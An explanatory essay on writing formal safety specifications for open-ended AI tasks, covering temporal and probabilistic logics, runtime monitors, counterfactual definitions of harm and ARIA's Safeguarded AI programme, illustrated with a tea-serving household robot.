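# Writing formal safety specifications for open-ended real-world AI tasks

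## What is a formal safety specification, and what does a proof against one show?

A formal safety specification is a statement, in a mathematical language, of what a system must not do or bring about. Because the language is exact, a computer can check whether a design satisfies the statement. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that engineers have long used formal methods for avionics controllers, medical devices and the process managers of operating systems. These systems have narrow jobs, so their designers know what the system can sense, what it can move and roughly what can go wrong. The designers of an AI system that runs errands in a house or works through an office's files know much less, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a trustworthy safety specification for it.

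Consider a home robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. A resident asks it for a cup of hot tea, and the request comes with three standing clauses:

1. Do not harm anyone.
2. Do not disturb the home needlessly.
3. Stay under the resident's control.

Most adults would understand these clauses well enough to act on them. A computer cannot check any of them as they stand.

A formal description of the robot starts with *states*. A state records the relevant facts about one instant, such as the arm's position, the cup's angle, the water's temperature and where the resident is standing. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run, from the request to the delivery and beyond. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false of a state, such as "the cup is upright". Predicates can only describe what the states record, so if the states leave out the cat, we can't specify anything about it.

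### Safety and liveness

In formal methods, "safety" has a technical meaning. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties that a correct program needs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport needed the distinction because the two kinds require different proofs.

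Lamport's first example was a pair of processes that share a buffer. One process puts messages in, the other takes them out, and the buffer holds at most *b* messages. The safety property is that the number of messages *n* always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, so that no process writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. The two processes can take turns in too many different orders to test them all. Lamport attached a condition to each point in the two programs, then showed that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process makes one of them false. Such a condition is called an *invariant*, and it proves the safety property for every order of turns.

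Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned Lamport's informal wording into definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. The two kinds of property then look like this:

- *P* is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside *P*, there is some number *i* such that the first *i* states of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, still give an execution outside *P*.
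- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that puts the whole execution in *P*.

A violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Boiling water never touches the resident" is a safety property. "The tea eventually arrives" is a liveness property, since the tea may still come after any delay. "The tea arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, provided the states include a clock, because once ten minutes pass without tea, the failure is final.

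Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction to hold the cup upright until it stands on the table combines a safety property, which forbids tilting the cup before then, with a liveness property, which requires the cup to reach the table eventually. The robot's specification needs both, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the safety property without bringing any tea.

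Authors in AI often use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors, whose framework comes next, say they use the word for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not in the strict sense of Alpern and Schneider. They would class a requirement that the robot eventually fetch help for a resident who has fallen as safety, while Lamport would class it as liveness.

### World model, specification and verifier

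Lamport's buffer exists entirely inside a computer, but the tea is in the physical world, so a proof about the robot needs some mathematical account of kitchens and people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

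Their Definition 3.1 reserves the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a system with a quantitative safety guarantee that these three components produce, under three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that holds in the limit of more computation.
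3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it should over-approximate them, that is, allow everything that can really happen and possibly more.

An appendix gives the same idea in symbols. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

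The set of distributions allows the model to leave some matters open. For example, nobody can predict whether the resident will reach for the cup while the robot is still holding it. The model can permit both possibilities without assigning a probability to either, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds in both cases.

The world model is included because people care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as "for no camera image does the controller command more than a certain speed". The first of the robot's clauses is about whether anybody gets burned, which is an outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues also use a household robot as an illustration, and its specification requires the robot to move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. That requirement is written in English, so the illustration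 shows where a formula would go but doesn't supply one.

### From what the machine does to what people want

An older scheme from software engineering shows more exactly how a statement about a machine can support a statement about the world. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three descriptions. The *requirement* R is a condition on the environment that the customer wants. The *environment assumptions* E are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The *specification* S describes the behaviour of the machine at its interface with the environment, and it may mention only events that the machine can detect or control. The work is complete when R follows from the other two:

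E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) stresses that the deduction must use no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else it relied on would be an unwritten assumption.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo, whose owner requires that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The specification therefore relies on facts about the environment. No visitor enters without first pushing, a locked barrier does not move, and at least 760 milliseconds pass between pushes. Given these facts, the specification can require the machine to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds whenever the pushes have used up the coins. The owner also requires that anyone who has paid can enter. No machine can strictly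 guarantee this, since a police cordon might stand in the way, so Jackson and Zave settled for requiring that the machine itself not prevent entry.

The same scheme works for one small part of the tea errand, with invented figures.

| Part | Content for the robot |
|---|---|
| Requirement R | No tea leaves the cup while the robot carries it. |
| Assumption E1 | The robot's standard portion of tea stays in the cup as long as the cup tilts less than 20° and accelerates at less than 1 m/s². |
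| Assumption E2 | The true tilt of the cup is within 2° of the angle that the software commands, and its true acceleration within 0.1 m/s² of the commanded one. |
| Assumption E3 | Nothing except the gripper moves or strikes the cup. |
| Specification S | While the gripper holds the cup, the software never commands a tilt above 15° or an acceleration above 0.8 m/s². |

If the software satisfies S, then by E2 and E3 the cup never tilts more than 17° or accelerates at more than 0.9 m/s². Both figures are below the limits in E1, so the tea stays in the cup, as R requires. The robot needs no sensor for spilled tea, just as the turnstile needs none for entries.

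If the resident's elbow knocks the cup, the software still satisfies S and every step of the deduction is still valid, but E3 is false and tea spills on the floor. Jackson describes the general case, in which the hardware works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the result may still be disastrous.

Jackson and Zave use "specification" to mean a description of the machine at its interface, while Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean a description of acceptable effects in the world, which is closer to what Jackson and Zave call a requirement. The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme plays the role of Jackson and Zave's environment assumptions. In both schemes, a result about the machine implies something about the world only when combined with a description of the world.

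### The argument that a proof serves

People want a proof because they want to conclude that the robot is safe enough to have in the house. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. In the model, the system meets the specification.
2. The model covers reality: whatever can happen around the real system, as far as it bears on the specification, can also happen in the model.
3. A system that meets the specification is acceptably safe.

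A proof supplies only the premise about the model, but that is still much more than testing can supply. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that a safety claim covers every input and every number of steps, while a test covers one input and one finite run. Passed tests therefore establish the claim only if they are known to cover every case. A finite proof can establish it by using an invariant, as in the case of Lamport's buffer. The proof shows that the invariant holds in every initial state, that every step preserves it, and that it rules out a violation. For the robot, "if the gripper holds a cup, the commanded tilt is at most 15°" could be such an invariant, and an engineer could establish it from the code without tracing any runs.

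Kang and Kim list four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system: the verifier accepts only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind it is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. The proof itself establishes none of these conditions. The first two determine whether the proof is mathematically sound, so the premise that the system meets the specification in the model depends on them. The last two are close to the remaining premises of the argument above. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise states that formal verification provides a full guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also concluded that the methods of its time could not support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

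The premise that the model covers reality has to be tested by observation, such as measuring how far cups tilt before they spill and how often elbows intrude. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that accurate forecasts are not sufficient evidence, since a model can predict well without representing the assumptions on which a safety claim depends. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model carries over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies a specification over *n* steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million.

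The premise that meeting the specification amounts to acceptable safety is a different kind of premise. The robot could carry the cup without spilling and then hand it, at 90°C, to a resident with a tremor, who is scalded. E would have been true, the software would have obeyed S, and R would have held for the whole journey. "No tea leaves the cup while the robot carries it" was a proxy for "do not harm anyone", and it did not cover the handover. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) concludes that where a requirement exists only in natural language, no proof can in general establish that a formal version is faithful to it, so an authorised person must judge whether to accept it. The paper makes an exception for requirements that were formal to begin with, such as a data format, but the robot's three clauses were not. One could try to formalise "acceptably safe" and prove that the specification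 implies it, but somebody would then have to judge whether the new formula was faithful.

### Open-ended tasks

For many systems, all three premises can be established. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers, but becomes harder as AI systems work in more general settings without a well-defined scope. Jackson's lift is an easy case. It has floors, a car, a motor, doors, buttons and sensors, and an engineer can write down that the sensor at a floor is on when the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.

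A task is *open-ended* when no such inventory exists. For the tea errand, at least four lists have no natural end:

- *Situations.* The power fails while the kettle is heating, or a visiting toddler is asleep on the kitchen floor.
- *Tools.* If the cup is on a high shelf, the robot may use a chair or a broom to reach it, and if it has an internet connection it may order tea from a shop.
- *Affected people.* An overflowing sink floods the neighbour downstairs, who never agreed to any of this.
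- *Outcomes.* The tea reacts badly with a new medicine, or the resident gives up walking to the kitchen and loses strength.

Gaps in the lists of situations and tools mostly weaken the claim that the model covers reality. Gaps in the lists of people and outcomes also weaken the claim that meeting the specification is enough, because a specification that leaves out the neighbour permits flooding her. More diligence alone will not close these gaps. Even for systems as narrow as lifts and theatre bookings, Jackson observes that any general statement about an informal environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases.

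Designers can shorten some of the lists of assumptions by changing the surroundings instead of the software, which Jackson calls environment engineering. For example, a tight lid on the cup makes most of the assumptions about tilt and elbows unnecessary, although it doesn't help the neighbour downstairs.

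## Which formal languages can state what must not happen?

The tea robot's designers cannot list every situation it may meet, but they can still use a formal language to write rules about the ones they have thought of. Each language below builds on predicates such as "the cup is upright", which must already be defined. The languages differ in whether they can also express order in time, measured amounts, probabilities or comparisons between runs, so a rule that takes one line in one language may be impossible to write in another.

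### Order and amounts within one run

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into computer science with *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. It joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→), and with four operators:

- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- G φ: φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ: φ holds now or in some later state.
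- φ U ψ: φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does hold eventually.

The safety property G (carrying → upright) forbids the robot from ever tipping a cup it is carrying. The liveness property G (fallen → F called_help) requires the robot to eventually call for help after every fall. A system satisfies a formula if all its traces do. For a model with finitely many states, a program called a model checker can decide this automatically.

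LTL cannot measure time or express quantities. A rule that the robot must "eventually" call for help is satisfied even if it calls next week, and a cup tilted slightly too far counts the same as a cup turned upside down. Designers can count steps with the "next" operator, X, but the formulas soon become clumsy, and counting steps measures time only if every step lasts equally long.

Signal temporal logic (STL), from Maler and Nickovic's *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), removes both limits. Its predicates are inequalities between measured quantities, and its operators have time intervals. G[0,60] (d ≥ 0.5) means that for the next 60 seconds the distance *d* to the nearest person stays at least half a metre. G (fallen → F[0,30] called_help) means that the robot must call for help within 30 seconds of a fall.

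Later researchers gave STL formulas a numerical score, called the robustness or margin, in addition to a true or false value. The inequality d ≥ 0.5 has the score d − 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the lowest score over its interval, and F takes the highest.

Suppose the rule is "always at least 0.5 m from a person" and the robot measures distances of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. The scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 m, so the margin for the run is the smallest of these, 0.1 m. The robot kept the rule at those three moments, and would have kept it even if every measurement had been wrong by up to 0.1 m. A fourth reading of 0.4 m would bring the margin to −0.1 m, a violation.

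The calculation covers only the moments when the gap was measured. If the readings are one second apart and the gap can change by up to 1 metre per second, the resident could have come much closer between the last two readings. The gap could have shrunk from 0.8 m to 0.2 m in 0.6 seconds, then widened to 0.6 m in the remaining 0.4 seconds. Under the same limit on speed, readings of 0.8 m and 0.6 m taken 0.4 seconds apart would have ruled out a violation between them. That limit is an environment assumption, and the margin is reliable only if the assumption is correct.

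Margins also mix units. If a rule covers both distance and the temperature of the tea, its margin is the smaller of, say, 0.1 m and 5 °C, which can't be compared until someone decides how many degrees should equal a centimetre.

A harder problem is that rules in both logics must hold in every run. A resident can lunge faster than the robot can retreat, so no controller can guarantee the half-metre rule in a model that permits lunging. The designers can either assume that residents never lunge or accept a guarantee weaker than certainty.

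### Probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), from Hansson and Jonsson's *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994), makes weaker demands possible. A PCTL formula is true or false of a state in a probabilistic model, where each state has a probability distribution over the next one. Its main operator, P, puts a bound on the chance that the run from that state onwards behaves in a given way. With steps of one second, a rule for a ten-minute trip is:

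P≤0.000001 [ F≤600 injured ]

That is, the chance of an injury within 600 steps is at most one in a million. PCTL formulas can also be nested. P≥1 [ G P≤0.001 [ F≤5 spilled ] ] requires that, with probability 1, the robot never enters a state where the chance of a spill within five seconds exceeds one in a thousand. A robot that balances the cup on one finger breaks this rule even if nothing spills. LTL cannot express the rule, because the trace of a lucky run contains no spill.

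A bound per trip can look stricter than it is. If each trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one injury in 10,000 trips is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 per cent. At ten trips a day, one robot reaches that number in under three years. A million such robots would injure about ten people a day. The specification therefore has to name the period and the number of robots as well as the probability.

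Independence affects who bears the risk more than it affects the total. Suppose one home in 10,000 has a glass door that the robot cannot detect. Each trip in that home carries a 1 per cent chance of injury, and trips in other homes carry none. The average over all homes is still one in a million per trip, but the household with the glass door is practically certain to suffer an injury within 10,000 trips. Designers can exclude this by treating each home as a separate starting state and requiring the bound to hold in every possible starting state, instead of on average.

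PCTL does not distinguish injuries that the robot causes from those that would have happened anyway. If the resident is hurt tripping over her own slippers, the formula above counts that injury too. PCTL also cannot compare two runs, which some rules require.

### Comparing runs

Suppose the robot orders tea from an online shop, and the resident wants to keep her illness private. An order for decaffeinated tea reveals nothing if the robot would have placed the same order for a healthy person, so nobody can tell from one trace whether the robot kept the secret. The rule must require any two runs that differ only in the resident's medical record to produce the same orders.

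*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives the general definition. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of traces. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of them. "Deliveries take five minutes on average" is another hyperproperty, because one slow delivery doesn't show that the system violates it.

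HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), extends LTL with "for all traces" (∀) and "there is a trace" (∃). In a simplified notation, the privacy rule is:

∀π ∀π′: G same_requests(π, π′) → G same_orders(π, π′)

Here same_requests means the two runs agree on everything relevant except the medical record. An engineer can check such a rule by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one larger system. The privacy rule then becomes an ordinary property of the pair, and a counterexample is two runs.

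The rule may be stricter than the resident wants. If her heart condition calls for decaffeinated tea, the robot cannot order that tea for her unless it does so for everyone. A designer who wants to allow the order must write an exception, which lets the shop learn something about her condition.

Basic HyperLTL has no probabilities or measured amounts, although researchers have built extensions with both. HyperLTL also does not identify which run would have taken place this afternoon, with the same resident in the same mood, if the robot had stayed on its dock, because that requires a causal model.

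### Comparing with what would have happened

A causal model describes how each variable depends on others and on background chance. To answer a counterfactual question, one changes part of the model, such as the robot's controller, keeps the background chances as they were, and computes the result. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote a safety specification in this form. The document set out the plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In slightly simplified notation the formula is:

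Prob over ω [ for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*) in World(controller, ω) and not Harmed(*v*) in World(do nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Each ω is one way all the unknowns could turn out, including when the resident will stumble and when the power will fail. For each ω, the model produces two histories, one with the AI controller and one in which the system does nothing. The formula counts the ω for which somebody is harmed in the first history but not in the second.

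In an invented example, ω has 100,000 equally likely values. The resident gets scalded in 12 of them when the robot is at work, and in 30 when it is idle and she makes her own tea. Five values appear in both groups. The formula leaves those out and counts 12 − 5 = 7 cases, which is below the limit of 10, so the robot passes. A PCTL rule with the same limit would count all 12, and the robot would fail.

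The result depends on the overlap of 5, which no experiment can measure directly because nobody can observe the same afternoon both with and without the robot. Separate trials under each condition could establish the 12 and the 30, but from those totals alone, the count could be anything from 0 to 12, on either side of the limit. Only the causal model can determine the count, so this kind of specification depends more on its world model than a PCTL bound does.

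The formula also doesn't count benefits, so the 25 scalds the robot prevents in the example do not offset the 7. Harm to one person counts the same as harm to fifty. A robot that always does nothing passes with a score of zero, even if it stands beside a resident who has fallen, so the designers need a separate rule that requires it to help. The formula also doesn't define "Harmed", so someone must define it separately.

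### Why a reward function cannot replace these languages

Many researchers who train AI agents instead state goals as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step based on the current state, the action and the next state. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards…* that such functions cannot express most tasks of three kinds: those with several objectives, those that depend on attitudes to risk, and those called "modal".

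A small example shows one reason. Let the rule be "deliver as much tea as possible, provided that the chance of injury per trip is at most one in a million", and compare three ways of acting:

| Way of acting | Trips on which tea arrives | Injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.5 |
| Hasty | 100% | 1.5 |
| Toss a coin before each trip to choose between careful and hasty | 95% | 1.0 |

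Under the rule, tossing the coin is best. It stays within the limit and brings more tea than the careful way, and the rule forbids the hasty way. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the expected rewards of the other two, and an average cannot be higher than both. So no reward function ranks the three options as the rule does, however large its penalty for injuries. Engineers handle this by adding the limit as a separate constraint, and then the goal is no longer a reward function alone.

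"Modal" tasks concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a rule might require that a robot always be able to get back to its dock. If the balcony door locks behind the robot, it can't get back from the balcony. In one known house, an engineer could work out which places the robot could not return from and attach a penalty to each. The same reward function would be wrong in a house where the balcony door locks differently, because the function depends only on the steps the robot takes, not on the other steps it could take.

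Rewards also apply to one run at a time, so they generally cannot express the privacy rule or the comparison with an idle robot. Dalrymple and colleagues treat bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications. They exclude unbounded measures of how good the world is because they think a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once it has, it has no reason to go further, whereas a robot that can score unlimited points for tidiness always has a reason to keep tidying.

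### What a monitor can enforce

Designers who cannot prove in advance that a robot will obey a rule may try to enforce the rule while the robot runs. The simplest tool is a monitor, a program that follows the robot step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to observing and halting a run can enforce only safety properties.

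The proof relies on the monitor's limited information. The monitor sees only the steps so far of one run, so it cannot enforce the privacy rule, which requires comparing that run with others. It must also decide after finitely many steps, and it can halt a run only if every possible continuation would break the rule. Otherwise it might stop a run that the rule allows. Any rule that a monitor can enforce therefore meets Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property. The monitor can never halt a run for violating a liveness property such as "the tea eventually arrives", because the tea could still arrive later.

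Halting the robot cannot enforce every safety property. "The tea arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, but halting the robot at the tenth minute does not prevent the deadline from passing. Limits on probability need an indirect method, since how likely a run was cannot be determined from that run alone. A monitor could use a world model to estimate the risk at each step and halt the robot whenever the estimate exceeds a limit. This would enforce a safety property about the estimate, which protects people only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

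Halting can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a full kettle over somebody's lap. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For automated cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions.

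### Eight levels of specification

The formal language determines which rules designers can write. How many of people's concerns those rules cover is a separate question, and Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the possible approaches to it in eight levels.

| Level | What the system is held to | For the tea robot (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety specification | The robot brings tea, and nobody has said what it must avoid. |
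| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | A panel watches recorded trips and rates them. |
| 2 | A specification in natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model reads "do not harm anyone" and rules on each action. |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | G (d ≥ 0.5) |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that supply the meaning of some human concepts | The same rule, where a trained network decides what counts as a person. |
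| 5 | Specifications built from parts that AI writes and people audit in full | AI drafts rules for kettles, stairs and medicines, and experts check each one. |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express | A full definition of harm to a person, written by experts. |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | All three of the resident's clauses, along with everything she forgot to mention. |

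The levels are ordered by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. Logic first appears at Level 3, and most of the formulas above belong there. The counterfactual formula could fit any level from 3 to 6, depending on who or what defines "Harmed". Better logic alone does not move a specification up the table, because a rule about half a metre stays narrow however elegantly it is written.

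Narrow rules can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that a rule for a whole system may be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must keep its distance, even though nobody can state formally what it means to recognise every object correctly.

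Designers also don't have to commit to one language. For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked "rulebook" in which one rule may be a temporal formula and another a bound on a probability. A verifier then needs a common account of what all the rules mean, and ARIA set out to fund the development of such an account.

### ARIA's search for a common language

In the 2024 plan for ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple, then its director, set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. He wanted what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can write many kinds of model and join them together, because he expected any fixed vocabulary of things and relations to prove inadequate. Differential equations are one existing framework of this type.

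The tea robot's errand is hard to describe in one formal language. The arm moves continuously, while the kettle is either on or off. A cracked cup breaks with some probability, but nobody can sensibly assign a probability to what the resident will do next. A neural network controls the gripper. Engineers normally describe these parts in separate languages, but a proof about the whole errand needs them all in one language. Dalrymple therefore asked for a language whose models can have infinitely many states and can combine probabilities with uncertainty that has no assigned probabilities.

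Specifications in this language would be statements about how the modelled world may develop, including the bound on harm relative to doing nothing. Dalrymple gave a general form for the typical claim: for every value of a parameter θ, if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies in a stated range. If θ is the layout of the home, "for every value" means the bound has to hold in each home separately, which rules out the trick with the glass door.

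The plan centred on a "gatekeeper". AI models would consult experts and draft world models and specifications, and people would audit every change, which comes closest to Level 5. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, verified program would check the proof. Only a controller that passed this check would be used. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade scientists worldwide, so that the leading developers could agree to use their most capable AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

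The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18m for the machine-learning part of this work, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought they would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He widened the toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and teams of AI agents.

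Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the plan from May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18m had moved to the tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The plan keeps the common language. It also keeps the bound on harm relative to doing nothing, which she gives as an example of what a specification should be able to state.

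ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, although existing projects could run to their scheduled end. By November 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page described eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22m. Ammann still intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature. For now, though, the main demonstrations concern software and hardware, where a specification rarely has to define harm to a person. They can show whether AI makes proofs easier to produce, but they will do little to test Dalrymple's original claim that people can specify safety in the physical world.

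### What the language teams had delivered by late 2026

ARIA asked its language teams for one document, as long as a doctoral dissertation, that defines the languages. It would specify the grammar and exact meaning of world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 projects in this area, 15 active and 7 closed.

Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog, reported in November 2025 that all but a few of the teams had been released from the main project to pursue whatever they liked, leaving a smaller group with the central task. The remaining work consisted of software for programming with concepts from category theory, a general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and example applications. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how structures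 fit together, so it appeals to people who want to combine different kinds of models. According to the post, David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole arrangement by September 2026. Baez was not part of the project and apologised in advance for any errors.

The account does not seem to have appeared on time. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the definition as an intended output. In early October, none of the latest blog posts listed by the Topos Institute, a research organisation whose British branch employs Myers, were about it. A private draft may well exist, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

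The teams have published parts of the theory. Myers and Libkind set out early ideas in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025). Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Myers and Matteo Capucci, another funded researcher, on Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. The paper is about combining these functions when each part of a system relies on assumptions about the others. A common language would need such results to combine a proof about the kettle and a proof about the arm into a proof about the errand.

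Some working software also exists, though it does not amount to the common language. Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, the company that leads the programme's work on how people and AI write and review specifications together. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026) lists a database engine, a query language and an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time. He says the company hopes to add probabilistic proofs of safety. A HASH-led team has also built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

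CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute that Ammann also lists, still needed much work early in the year. In *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) explained that the tool treated every model as a structure from category theory, and that many scientific models, including systems of differential equations, do not usefully fit that form. He proposed a way to accommodate them. The tea errand would need some such extension before anyone could write its rules in CatColab, because a cooling cup or a swinging arm is normally modelled as a system of differential equations.

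## Can harm to a person be defined precisely enough to check?

Dalrymple's formula for ARIA limits the chance that a system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing, but it leaves "Harmed" undefined. Philosophers have long disputed the definition of harm. In 2022, two groups of computer scientists each published a definition that a computer can evaluate if people supply the inputs. Some inputs are facts that no experiment can fully establish, and others are value judgements.

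### Worse off than otherwise

Most of this work starts from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The account needs no list of injuries, because a scald, a theft or a bad investment counts as harm if it leaves her worse off. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) responds to five standard objections, two of which also make the account hard to turn into a specification.

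Pre-emption is a problem for defining harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The definition therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which hardly anyone would accept.

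Dalrymple's formula has the same defect. It doesn't count scalds that the robot caused if the resident would have been scalded anyway.

The other objection is that the account treats failing to benefit someone as harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same standard, a robot would harm the resident whenever it failed to offer a cup of tea that would have made the resident better off.

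### Causal models

Both formal definitions rely on a *structural causal model*, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes, except for background variables, whose values are set outside the model. A small model of the tea errand might have the equation "scald = the robot hands over the cup, and the tea is hot, and the resident's hand shakes", with the shaking as a background variable.

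One answers a counterfactual question by changing the robot's action and keeping the background values, as with Dalrymple's formula. If the hand shook, then according to the model there would have been no scald had the robot kept the cup. When the background values are unknown, the model assigns them probabilities, which are updated with whatever people observe about the day.

### Harm compared with a default action

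Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, add two things to the causal model. A utility function U states how good each outcome is for the person, and a default action ā serves as the standard of comparison. If the agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action could have produced. The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given everything that did happen. The second is the amount by which y\* would have been better, or zero if it would have been no better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the possible outcomes.

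Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. To work out who would have lived untreated, they assume that a patient's allergy is independent of her natural ability to recover, which implies that half of the allergic patients would have survived.

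| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two treatments have equal survival rates, yet Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Their definition of harm supports this preference, because it gives an expected harm of zero for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

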